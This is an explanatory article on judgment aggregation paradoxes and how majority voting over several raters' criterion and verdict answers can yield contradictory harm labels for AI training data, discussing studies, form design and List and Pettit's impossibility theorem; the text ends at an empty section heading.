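# Judgment aggregation paradoxes in turning several raters' harm judgments into AI training labels

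## How several raters' answers become one label, and how a majority can contradict itself

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine several people's yes/no answers to connected questions into one set of answers. It belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and grew out of research on courts with several judges. It starts from the fact that when a group votes question by question, the majority's answers can contradict one another even if each member's answers are consistent. AI developers face this problem when they ask several people whether a text is harmful, and on what grounds, and then reduce the answers to a single label for training a model.

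### From a rating form to a stored label

A developer usually shows an item, such as the last reply in a chatbot conversation, to a handful of raters, who each fill in a form. The form contains several *criteria*, which are yes/no questions such as "does it contain unfair bias?". A *decision rule* links the criteria to an *overall verdict*, harmful or safe. Under an *OR rule*, an item is harmful if it meets at least one criterion; under an *AND rule*, it is harmful only if it meets all of them. Raters may give the verdict themselves, or the developer's software may compute it from their answers to the criteria. The *profile* is the full table of answers on one item, with a row for each rater and a column for each question.

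The developer then stores the *majority* answer, the one that more than half of the raters gave, as the item's label. A model trains on many such pairs of text and label until it can predict the label for texts that nobody has rated.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a real form of this kind. Raters read conversations in which a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of content policy. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict unsafe, which is an OR rule. If a rater gave no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the verdict was unsure, and it was safe only if every answer was "no". In the smaller of the two collections, 104 raters each judged 350 conversations. Of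 the 36,400 verdicts, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

A pool of that size is unusual. According to Aroyo and colleagues, most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. When three raters' answers are stored as one label, later users of the data cannot tell whether the vote was unanimous or two to one, or which criteria the raters had in mind.

Some questions have the OR rule built into their wording. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reuses the larger DICES collection but replaces the full form with one question. The question lists types of harmful content, bias and misinformation, and asks whether the reply seems "unsafe overall for any reason". Respondents have to apply the OR rule in their heads, and their answers don't show which criterion led to them.

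We assume from here on that raters answer only yes or no and that their number is odd, so every question has a majority answer.

### The court case

Three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant's conduct breached it. This is an AND rule with two criteria. The judges answer as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
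|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Judge 3 can find a breach without a contract because, as Slavkovik (2016) explains in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, this judge believes that the conduct would have breached a contract had there been one. So all three judges have applied the law correctly to their own findings. But the majority answers in the bottom row are inconsistent with the law: there was a contract, the defendant breached it, and the defendant is not liable.

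*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) describes two ways of counting the votes in such a case. The *premise-based procedure* takes the majority on each criterion and applies the decision rule to the results. Two judges find a contract and two find a breach, so the defendant is liable. The *conclusion-based procedure* takes the majority of the judges' overall verdicts. Two judges would find for the defendant, so the defendant is not liable. The two procedures usually give the same verdict, as *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) points out, but here they give opposite ones.

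A reader commenting on *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, an online post about the problem, objects that there is no such thing as "the" majority, because each question has a different one. This description is right, and List and Pettit (2002) give the same diagnosis in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Judges 1 and 2 make up the majority for a contract, Judges 1 and 3 the majority for a breach, and only Judge 1 belongs to both. But the difficulty remains, because a court has to issue one ruling with reasons, and its readers will expect the reasons to support the ruling.

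List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces a similar example to Vacca in 1921, and Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, also mentions a version by Guilbaud from 1952. The recent literature begins with Kornhauser and Sager (1986), who complained in *Unpacking the Court* that theories of judging had treated it as a solitary act. Kornhauser introduced the name "doctrinal paradox" in 1992. The philosopher Philip Pettit and others then argued that the problem has little to do with legal doctrine, since promotion committees, trusts and political parties also have to reach decisions that fit their stated reasons. For example, if a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, those votes limit what it can consistently decide about the rest of the budget in September. Pettit called the general problem the "discursive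 dilemma". List and Pettit gave it a formal theory in 2002 and proved that it extends well beyond majority voting.

Mongin (2012) insists that the two names refer to distinct problems. List's review explains the difference: Kornhauser and Sager noticed that two procedures can give opposite outcomes, whereas the later work concerns inconsistency among the majority answers. The distinction has no practical effect for a form with a set of criteria, one verdict and one decision rule, because the majority answers break the rule exactly when the two procedures disagree.

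### The same contradiction in harm labels

The paradox Kornhauser and Sager published in 1986 resembles a harm form more closely than the contract case does. A defendant appeals a conviction on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury, and either ground is enough to reverse it. Judge A accepts only the complaint about the confession, Judge B accepts only the complaint about the jury, and Judge C accepts neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, although two of the three judges would reverse. Kornhauser and Sager thought it unfair to let the conviction stand, because A and B would each have overturned it if sitting alone. They also saw some merit in voting on each ground separately, because it helps a court rule consistently on confessions and on juries from case to case.

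A similar case can arise with raters instead of judges. Someone asks a chatbot for driving advice, and the reply recommends speeding up at amber lights, jokes that people of a certain nationality cannot park, and cites an accident statistic that may be invented. Three raters judge the reply under an OR rule with three criteria. Rater 1 objects only to the advice about amber lights, Rater 2 only to the joke, and Rater 3 only to the statistic.

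| | Facilitates harm? | Unfair bias? | Misinformation? | Overall verdict (OR rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | no | no | harmful |
| Rater 2 | no | yes | no | harmful |
| Rater 3 | no | no | yes | harmful |
| Share answering "yes" or "harmful" | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 3 in 3 |
| Majority | no | no | no | harmful |

The premise-based procedure gives the label "safe" because no criterion gets a majority, while the conclusion-based procedure gives "harmful" because every rater judged the reply harmful. Both labels come from the same nine answers and the same decision rule. A model trained on the premise-based label will learn to pass a reply that all the raters objected to.

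The split can reach unanimity only because the form has three criteria. If there were only two, and fewer than half of the raters flagged each one, at least one rater would have flagged neither, like Judge C in the criminal appeal.

How bad this looks depends on what the three raters meant. They may have had three separate worries, each of which the other two considered and dismissed. Or they may have had much the same worry and ticked different boxes for it, as can easily happen with a conspiracy theory about an ethnic group, which one person will call bias and another misinformation. Both situations produce the same table of ticks. The commenter on the online post suspects something like the second in the court case, where Judges 2 and 3 may agree that the contract did not forbid the conduct and differ only on whether to call that "no relevant obligation" or "no breach". If the raters shared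 a worry, the premise-based label "safe" is plainly an accident of the form's design. The label is easier to defend if their worries were separate, since two of the three raters rejected each charge.

An AND rule reverses the direction of the contradiction. Suppose a guideline defines hate speech as text that targets a protected group and is demeaning, and three raters apply it to a sarcastic post about a religious charity.

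| | Targets a protected group? | Is demeaning? | Hate speech (AND rule)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Rater 2 thinks the post is about believers but finds it mild. Rater 3 finds it demeaning but thinks the target is the charity's management. The premise-based label is "hate speech", although only one of the three raters would call it that. The pattern of answers is exactly the same as in the contract case.

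The same pattern can occur with more than three people. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama, 2018) describes a committee of any size that will deploy a network protocol only if it is both secure and scalable. One third of the members think it is both, one third think it is only secure, and one third think it is only scalable. Two thirds therefore judge the protocol secure and two thirds judge it scalable, but only one third support deploying it.

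List and Pettit also give an example with an AND rule and three criteria. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will vote for the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable, and each rejects a different one of these conditions. Every condition therefore gets two votes out of three, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout gives the table of the three raters. This works because if meeting any one criterion makes an item harmful, the item is safe only when it meets none of them, so an OR rule for "harmful" is an AND rule for "safe".

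### Which procedure is stricter

Under an OR rule, whenever the premise-based label is "harmful", the conclusion-based label is "harmful" too. If the premise-based label is "harmful", more than half of the raters answered "yes" to the same criterion. Under the OR rule, each of those raters has an overall verdict of "harmful", so the majority verdict is also "harmful". The converse fails, as in the example of the three raters, where the conclusion-based label is "harmful" but the premise-based label is not.

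Under an AND rule, the premise-based label is never more lenient than the conclusion-based label. If the conclusion-based label is "harmful", more than half of the raters answered "yes" to every criterion, so every criterion has a majority and the premise-based label is also "harmful". The converse fails here too, since in the hate-speech example the premise-based label is "harmful" but the conclusion-based label is not.

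A little notation makes it possible to see how far apart the two can drift. Let $v_k$ be the share of raters who answer "yes" to criterion $k$, out of $m$ criteria, and let $V$ be the share whose overall verdict is "harmful". Under an OR rule

$$\max_k v_k \;\le\; V \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_k v_k\Big),$$

because everyone who ticks a criterion has a harmful verdict, and every harmful verdict needs at least one tick. Under an AND rule

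$$\max\Big(0, \sum_k v_k-(m-1)\Big) \;\le\; V \;\le\; \min_k v_k.$$

A contradiction under an OR rule requires $V$ to be above one half while every $v_k$ is below it. The upper bound allows this once the $v_k$ add up to more than one half, which can easily happen on a long form. For example, if each of ten criteria is ticked by a different 6% of the raters, there is a 60% majority for "harmful".

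The bounds also show that the totals per criterion do not determine the conclusion-based label. In the harm profile, each criterion gets one vote out of three. If all three votes came from Rater 1, the totals would be the same, but two of the three raters would call the reply safe. Someone who kept only the totals could not tell these two items apart.

An auditor can use the expected direction of change to check for errors. If a team with an OR rule switches from the conclusion-based to the premise-based procedure, the number of harmful labels can only fall or stay the same, so a rise points to a mistake. This is guaranteed only under three conditions. First, each rater's verdict must follow the decision rule. That is automatic when software computes the verdict but far from certain when raters give it directly, since a rater may tick "unfair bias" for a mild joke and still call the reply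 safe. Second, the threshold must be more than half for both criteria and verdicts. Third, the rule must be purely OR or purely AND. If a guideline counts a text as hate speech when it threatens violence, or when it both targets a protected group and is demeaning, the premise-based label can be stricter than the conclusion-based one for some items and more lenient for others.

Kornhauser and Sager thought neither way of counting was always better. In 1993 they advised judges who face the paradox to discuss it and take a "metavote" on the procedure, considering factors such as whether the outcome or the rationale matters more and how serious the consequences are. Raters who never meet can't do this, so the choice falls to whoever writes the aggregation code, who may not realize there is a choice to make.

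### Judgments, preferences and rankings

All of this concerns judgments, which Kornhauser and Sager distinguished from preferences in 1986. People have the last word on their own preferences. If one diner prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong and neither has a reason to reconsider. But if they make conflicting judgments about which food is healthier, at least one of them must be mistaken, and the disagreement gives both a reason to think again. A parent who lets three children vote between the cinema and miniature golf is collecting preferences, while horse race organisers who ask three stewards whether one jockey cut off another are collecting judgments, because they want to find out what happened.

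The same pattern of votes can be troubling for judgments and harmless for preferences. In an example from Kornhauser and Sager's 2004 article, three friends choose between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, while Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant does. Jane still votes for the bistro because it is around the corner. Most of the friends believe that quality should decide, and most believe that the rib restaurant wins on quality, yet most want to eat at the bistro. This is formally a paradox, but the friends should just go to the bistro, and nobody needs to examine their reasons.

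Some harm ratings are hard to classify as either judgments or preferences. Raters use judgment to decide whether a reply contains a false claim, but whether a joke about a nationality amounts to unfair bias may depend on who is reading. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately treat such differences between raters as diversity, without assuming that a developer should remove them. Still, Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 definition of judgment is broad enough to cover most labelling work, because it requires only that people share criteria for settling disputes, not that the "right" answer be objectively true. A written guideline provides such criteria, and a rater who applies it is judging whether the text meets them, even if the people who wrote it chose the criteria to suit their own taste. If a developer has no guideline and only wants to know how many people would object to a reply, for whatever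 reason, then the raters are more like the three friends, and their overall verdicts are what matter.

Preferences also have a majority paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three raters rank three replies from best to worst. Rater 1 ranks them A, B, C, Rater 2 ranks them C, A, B, and Rater 3 ranks them B, C, A. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority ranking is circular. Grandi rewrites such rankings as answers to three yes/no questions: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is A better than C? Rater 1 answers yes, yes, yes; Rater 2 answers yes, no, no; and Rater 3 answers no, yes, no. These are the same answers the three judges gave. In Grandi's general definition, a paradox occurs whenever every individual respects some constraint and the group's result breaks it. The constraint for labels is the decision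 rule, and for rankings it is that anyone who puts A above B and B above C must put A above C.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem generalises Condorcet's circle. It shows that, under mild conditions, a method that settles each pair of options from the votes on that pair alone can always return a consistent ranking only if one person dictates the result. Kornhauser and Sager argued that this is the wrong model for a court. A court has to choose one outcome and does not need to rank the others, and reaching the correct answer matters more than faithfully reflecting its members' views. They observed that if one judge were infallible, a dictatorship by that judge would be desirable. The argument also applies to a harm label, which takes one of two values and does not rank anything. But yes/no labels can still face impossibility results, because List and Pettit's 2002 proof applies directly to judgments.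 *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares that proof with the established results on preferences.

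## Choosing whether to ask raters for criteria, an overall verdict or both

The developer first has to decide whether raters will answer the criteria, give an overall verdict or do both. If raters answer only the criteria, software applies the decision rule to each rater's answers and produces a *computed verdict*. A rater who judges the item as a whole gives a *direct verdict*. The choice limits what the developer can do with the answers later. It can also change the answers, because people who go through a list of criteria may reach different verdicts from people who judge the item as a whole.

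### What each design allows later

| | Criteria only | Verdict only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based label | yes | no | yes |
| Conclusion-based label from computed verdicts | yes | no | yes |
| Conclusion-based label from direct verdicts | no | yes | yes |
| New labels when the decision rule changes | yes | no | yes, from the criteria |
| Check on whether raters follow the decision rule | no | no | yes |

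*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) contains a typical verdict-only form. Annotators decide whether a chatbot's response is "unsafe or not", and they mark the whole response unsafe if any part of it is. As with the single question in SimBench, the stored answer doesn't show why the annotator chose it.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) describes a criteria-only method in which annotators pick the guidelines that apply to a text without seeing the classes those guidelines lead to. Software maps the guidelines to classes afterwards, so a developer that later needs different classes can change the mapping and keep the ratings. For example, a company that decided political statements no longer make a reply unsafe could drop that criterion and recompute every verdict, whereas with a verdict-only form it would have to pay for new ratings.

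In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and chatbot answers, crowdworkers check each pair against 14 categories of harm before it gets an overall label of safe or unsafe. The larger version has 99,734 distinct pairs with an average of 3.34 annotations each, and crowdworkers agreed on the overall label about 82% of the time. Ruggeri and colleagues object to collecting both criteria judgments and overall verdicts because it requires two annotations instead of one, the direct verdicts become obsolete when the rule changes, and annotators may settle on a verdict first and then choose reasons to fit it.

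Asking for criteria also takes more time. Ruggeri and colleagues had two annotators label 200 news sentences as subjective or objective, while two others only picked which of 12 guidelines applied. A batch of 100 sentences took about 60 minutes with the direct question and 150 with the guidelines. Agreement on the resulting classes was similar. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.54 and 0.62 in the two batches with the direct question, against 0.46 and 0.58 with the guidelines. But the guidelines provided more information. The pair using them chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, and in 66 of those cases their choices still led to the same class. A verdict-only form would have recorded all 66 as agreement. With only two people per design, the study is too small to show which one gives better labels.

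### Judging features and judging violations

A verdict computed from a rater's answers about the criteria should match the verdict the rater gives directly. If a rule prohibits obscene comments and someone finds a comment obscene, they should also judge that it breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether asking about the criteria and asking about the rule produce the same verdicts.

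The researchers wrote four fictional rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule listed three features, and an item violated the rule if it had any one of them (an OR rule). The forum guidelines, for example, prohibited obscene language, threats, and negative comments about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule and recruited 3,373 crowdworkers in all.

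Twenty participants judged each item in each of two conditions, and nobody took part in both conditions for the same rule. In the criteria-only condition, participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers applied the OR rule to each participant's answers. In the condition that asked for both a verdict and criteria, participants read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

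Computed verdicts were harsher on average under all four rules. The share of participants with a "violation" verdict was higher by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The absolute difference between the two shares was about 10 points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. The average shift in one direction is the better measure because the absolute differences partly reflect chance. Two groups of 20 people from the same population would differ by about 10 points on an item that a fifth of people flag.

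Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The two conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals that participants found most contentious. They differed significantly on only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of items even when the conditions don't differ, so this figure is no evidence of a difference on particular comments. The average shift across all comments was still significant. The comment results matter here because the forum guidelines are the closest of the four rules to a harm form.

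The computed verdicts still differed from the direct ones when participants answered the feature questions knowing their purpose, for example that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The researchers added this condition because the people who saw the rule might have judged differently only because they knew more about the context. A skirt can be too short for an office but unremarkable at a party. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the computed verdicts. For comments, the share of significantly different items rose from about 4% to 10%. In further checks on part of the data, it made no significant difference whether participants gave the verdict before or after judging the features, or whether they judged "violation" or "compliance".

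Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether it breaks a rule, because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while a wrong answer about a feature only misdescribes the item. Participants who were shown the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Raters who answer both parts may therefore tick fewer features than they would have without the rule, even when their features and verdicts are consistent. So a developer can't measure the gap by counting the forms in which a rater's answers conflict.

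The difference carried over to trained models. The researchers trained an image classifier and a language model on each kind of label and tested them on direct verdicts. They used each participant's answers separately instead of taking majorities. Models trained on computed verdicts were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. On average, accuracy fell as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted, or when 50% to 95% of the data was removed. For comments, switching the language model to direct verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with computed verdicts improved it by only 2.1%.

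This comparison counts direct verdicts as the correct answers. Balagopalan and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that an automated system should reproduce the judgments people actually reach, though they leave open whether it is better to settle the facts or the verdict first. A developer who thinks people are too lenient with borderline content could read the same results as a reason to ask for criteria. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary chatbot traffic, where most items are clearly harmless.

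### Why this gap is not a discursive dilemma

Balagopalan and colleagues found the gap in raters' individual verdicts, before any votes were counted. A discursive dilemma, by contrast, comes from counting the votes of raters who each follow the decision rule.

A contradiction created by aggregation can look the same in a dataset as one that raters introduced themselves. Suppose five raters judge a reply containing a mild joke about a nationality, using a form that asks for both criteria and an overall verdict. All five tick "unfair bias", but three call the reply safe. The majority answers are therefore "yes" to unfair bias and "safe" overall, which breaks the OR rule that a reply is harmful if it meets any criterion. This contradiction came from the three raters who broke the rule in their own answers. If software had computed each rater's verdict from the criteria they ticked, all five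 verdicts would have been "harmful" and the majority answers would have been consistent.

The two problems can also offset each other, so that a team notices neither. Suppose a different 20% of raters tick each of three criteria, and one tick is enough for a computed verdict of "harmful". Then 60% of raters have that verdict, but the premise-based label is "safe" because no criterion has a majority. If only 45% of a second group call the item harmful when asked directly, the majority of direct verdicts is also "safe", and comparing these two labels shows no conflict. To isolate the discursive dilemma, the team has to compute each rater's verdict from that rater's own criteria and compare the majority of those verdicts with the premise-based label.

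### Raters' own views or a fixed policy

Whether a lenient direct verdict is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *descriptive annotation*, in which raters give their own views, from *prescriptive annotation*, in which they apply one policy whatever they think of it. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content rules needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset creators never choose between the two, so their labels neither record the range of opinion nor consistently reflect one policy.

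They had 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second group said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. Telling annotators to apply criteria evidently does little to increase agreement unless the criteria are spelled out.

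Under prescriptive annotation, the decision rule is part of the policy, so a rater who ticks "unfair bias" and then answers "safe" has either made an error or found a gap in the guidelines. Under descriptive annotation, the same rater has expressed a view that the rule fails to capture, and replacing it with a computed verdict would discard the opinion the developer asked for. Röttger and colleagues note that descriptive annotation may need dozens or hundreds of raters per item to give a representative picture of opinion, and that any single label, by majority vote or otherwise, discards the diversity the developer set out to record.

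Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for questions about features rather than violations, and say that both of Röttger and colleagues' paradigms are descriptive in this sense. The label seems a little strained for the group with detailed guidelines, since deciding whether a post meets a policy's criteria for hate speech is close to deciding whether it violates the policy. From here on, "descriptive" has Röttger and colleagues' meaning.

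### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

No direct replication of the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues appears to have been published in these years, but some later work is relevant to parts of it.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) studied hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. In a pilot with one overall question, annotators barely agreed (kappa 0.175). The researchers then asked two questions instead, whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively, and combined the answers with an AND rule. With this design, alpha was between 0.43 and 0.49. This was not a controlled comparison, so the split may not explain all of the improvement. The separate answers did show that annotators disagreed more about the negative portrayal than about the topic.

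They also had a language model, GPT-5.2, label the same 25,974 comments both ways. It flagged 30.2% of them with one question and 21.8% with two. The researchers think the single question led the model to flag almost any comment that combined words about immigration with a negative tone. The two-question labels were closer to the human labels, but the humans had also used the two-question form, which favours that form in the comparison.

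Separate criteria made verdicts more lenient here and harsher in the study by Balagopalan and colleagues. The decision rules may explain part of this. Each criterion gives raters another chance to call an item harmful under an OR rule, or to clear it under an AND rule. With three criteria and an OR rule, a rater who gets 5% of answers wrong would wrongly flag about 14% of harmless items. With two criteria and an AND rule, the same rater would wrongly clear about 10% of items that meet both.

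*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison of agreement because the same three experts gave both kinds of rating. For 173 dangerous scientific queries, they scored how executable a model's response was and how much risk it added to what is already public, and then how harmful it was overall. Alpha was 0.81 and 0.77 for the two criteria but 0.57 for overall harm. Li and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on overall harm to experts weighing the two criteria differently. Combining the two scores with a fixed formula removes that source of disagreement, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and the experts may have had good reasons for theirs.

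The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares two ways of having language models check whether a reference text supports an answer, either piece by piece or with one overall question. Asking one overall question was 1.75 to 7 points more accurate on a dataset with long lists of answers, but on another dataset, checking piece by piece was at least as accurate for every model.

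### When a rater's own answers conflict

Suppose a form asks for both criteria and an overall verdict, under an OR rule that counts an item as harmful if and only if it meets at least one criterion. A rater can break the rule by ticking a criterion and answering "safe", or by ticking nothing and answering "harmful". Ticking nothing and answering "harmful" often means that the list is missing a criterion. The developer can keep inconsistent forms, ask the rater about them or discard them.

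Keeping both the raters' criterion judgments and their overall verdicts preserves the evidence, but the developer must still choose which verdict to use as the label. A verdict computed from the criterion judgments fits prescriptive annotation if the developer trusts the written rule, while the raters' direct verdict fits descriptive annotation.

Querying means asking the rater to look again. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements with one another. They had first given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different but compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Conflicts within one rater's form may often have equally simple causes. The query should show both answers without suggesting which to change. Psychological experiments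 cited by Balagopalan and colleagues found that people adjust their view of the facts to fit an emerging verdict, so a rater who is only warned about a conflict may untick a box that was right.

Discarding conflicting forms is the simplest option. The quality control in *SentGuard* (2026) removes examples with missing fields or inconsistent final states. This makes sense when the cause is a software fault or careless clicking, but it can change labels. In the example of the mild joke, five raters called the reply safe by three votes to two. If the developer discards the three conflicting forms, the label becomes "harmful" by two votes to none, and the stored data contain no disagreement. Conflicts are likely to be most common on borderline items, so a dataset cleaned this way will look more clear-cut than the raters found the items.

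It is safer to set a rule for handling unclear or missing answers before the ratings come in. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) sets out such a rule, which rejects a test item if at least half of the annotators flag it as unclear or if anyone leaves a deciding question blank.

### Vague criteria and "unsure" answers

Some disagreement comes from the wording of the criteria. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several meanings, from vague terms like "tall", which have one meaning but no sharp boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague, because even someone who takes it to mean emotional harm will find borderline cases.

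A developer can deal with an ambiguous criterion by saying which meaning counts or by splitting it into several questions. Under an OR rule, splitting can change the label even when no rater has changed their mind about the reply. If 60% of raters tick "harmful content", the criterion has a majority. If the developer splits it into three kinds of harm and a different 20% of raters tick each one, none has a majority and the premise-based label changes to "safe". Splitting does little for a vague criterion, and worked examples close to the boundary are more useful there.

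Clearer wording may also produce agreement on the wrong thing. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had one of five language models rewrite the criteria on which the five disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, alpha among the five rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither measure clearly improved. The raters in this study were models, but a developer who edits guidelines until human raters agree should still check that their shared reading matches what the policy means.

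Better wording can't remove every disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) attributes some disagreement over safety labels to unclear policy and some to operational failures, such as rating the user's unsafe question when the task is to rate the reply. Raters also have different values, for example about sexual content, and will still disagree over these however precise the question is.

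Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that when raters can answer only yes or no, a rater who finds both answers reasonable still has to pick one, and that pick looks the same in the data as a firm opinion. They propose letting raters select every reasonable answer, or adding a "maybe" option for cases where both are reasonable. When they tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they found by allowing for raters' uncertainty.

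Once raters can answer "unsure", the decision rule has to define how that answer affects the verdict. The DICES form makes it a third verdict. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a dataset about mental health crises, instead has annotators assign no label unless there are clear indicators. That default is risky on a long form with an OR rule. If a rater thinks each of three criteria has an independent 40% chance of applying, the probability that at least one applies is 78%, yet treating each doubt as a "no" gives the verdict "safe". The rater could sensibly tick nothing and still judge the reply harmful, but only a direct verdict would record that judgment.

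### What speaks for each design

Asking raters about each criterion and computing the verdict from their answers suits a developer who applies a written policy and expects to revise it. The developer can recompute the labels after a revision and see which criterion causes the disagreement. However, raters take longer to complete the form, and an OR rule will probably flag more borderline items than raters would if asked for an overall verdict. The developer must also be confident that the list of criteria is complete, because raters can't report a harm that isn't on it.

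A verdict-only form is reasonable when the developer only wants to count objections, or when the budget allows only one question. It may also suit a system that has to reproduce human rulings, which is the use Balagopalan and colleagues have in mind. But nobody can later test such data for a discursive dilemma or find out whether the raters applied the policy or their own taste.

Asking for both gives the most information per rater. It suits pilots and audits, where conflicts between a rater's criteria and verdict can expose missing criteria and badly worded questions before the main round of labelling. It does not show which criteria the same raters would have ticked without seeing the overall question. To find that out, a developer can collect criteria from most raters and send a random sample of items to a separate group who read the policy and give only a verdict. Those direct verdicts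 can also serve as a test set for the trained model. Balagopalan and colleagues call such testing the simplest precaution for anyone who uses a model to judge violations.

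## Checking whether a rating form can produce contradictory labels

Whether majority labels can contradict the decision rule depends on how the form's questions are linked, so a developer can check the form before anyone rates an item. If the links allow a contradiction, changing the voting threshold will rarely remove it. List and Pettit proved this in 2002 for every procedure that shares a few basic features with majority voting.

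### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose an AND rule or an OR rule links two criteria to an overall verdict. A labelling procedure takes the raters' answers and returns a label for each of the three questions. List and Pettit's theorem says that, with two or more raters, no procedure meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires of the procedure |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | It works on every profile in which each rater answers all the questions and follows the decision rule. |
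| Complete and consistent output | Every question gets exactly one label, and the labels together obey the decision rule. |
| Anonymity | All raters count equally, so exchanging two raters' forms changes no label. |
| Systematicity | The same rule decides every proposition, from the votes on that proposition alone. |

Systematicity is a stronger condition than it looks, because it treats "the reply is harmful" and "the reply is not harmful" as two propositions. If two votes out of three are enough for "harmful", then two votes must also be enough for "not harmful", "biased" and "not biased". The label for the verdict also cannot depend on how raters answered the criteria.

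Majority voting with an odd number of raters meets every condition except consistency. A two-thirds rule also treats all raters alike and all propositions alike, but it gives no answer when a panel of five splits three to two.

The theorem assumes ideal raters, who leave nothing blank and never break the decision rule. List and Pettit point out that this assumption makes the result stronger, because a procedure that fails on complete, consistent forms still fails when incomplete or inconsistent forms are also allowed.

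### The proof for three raters

Take two criteria, an AND rule and the pattern of answers from the court case.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Harmful (AND rule)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Votes for "yes" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Votes for "no" | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under anonymity and systematicity, whether a proposition is accepted depends only on how many raters vote for it. So two votes are enough either for every proposition or for none.

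Suppose two votes are enough. Then both criteria get the label "yes" and the verdict gets "not harmful", which breaks the AND rule.

Now suppose two votes are not enough. Criterion 1 can't get "yes", and since every question needs a label, it gets "no". Only one rater voted "no", so one vote must be enough, and by systematicity it is enough for any answer to any question. Criterion 2 therefore also gets "no", while Rater 1's vote makes the verdict "harmful". The item is now labeled harmful without meeting either criterion, which breaks the AND rule again. Every procedure falls under one of these two cases, so none can avoid breaking the rule.

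The proof extends to any larger odd panel if raters are added in pairs, with one answering "yes" to everything and the other "no" to everything. Each pair adds one "yes" and one "no" to every proposition, so the argument still holds. For an even panel, the developer only needs a profile in which half the raters say "harmful" and half say "not harmful". The two labels then have equal support, so the procedure must treat them equally and accept both or neither. The same proof works for an OR rule if "yes" and "no" are swapped throughout.

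### How the links determine what is possible

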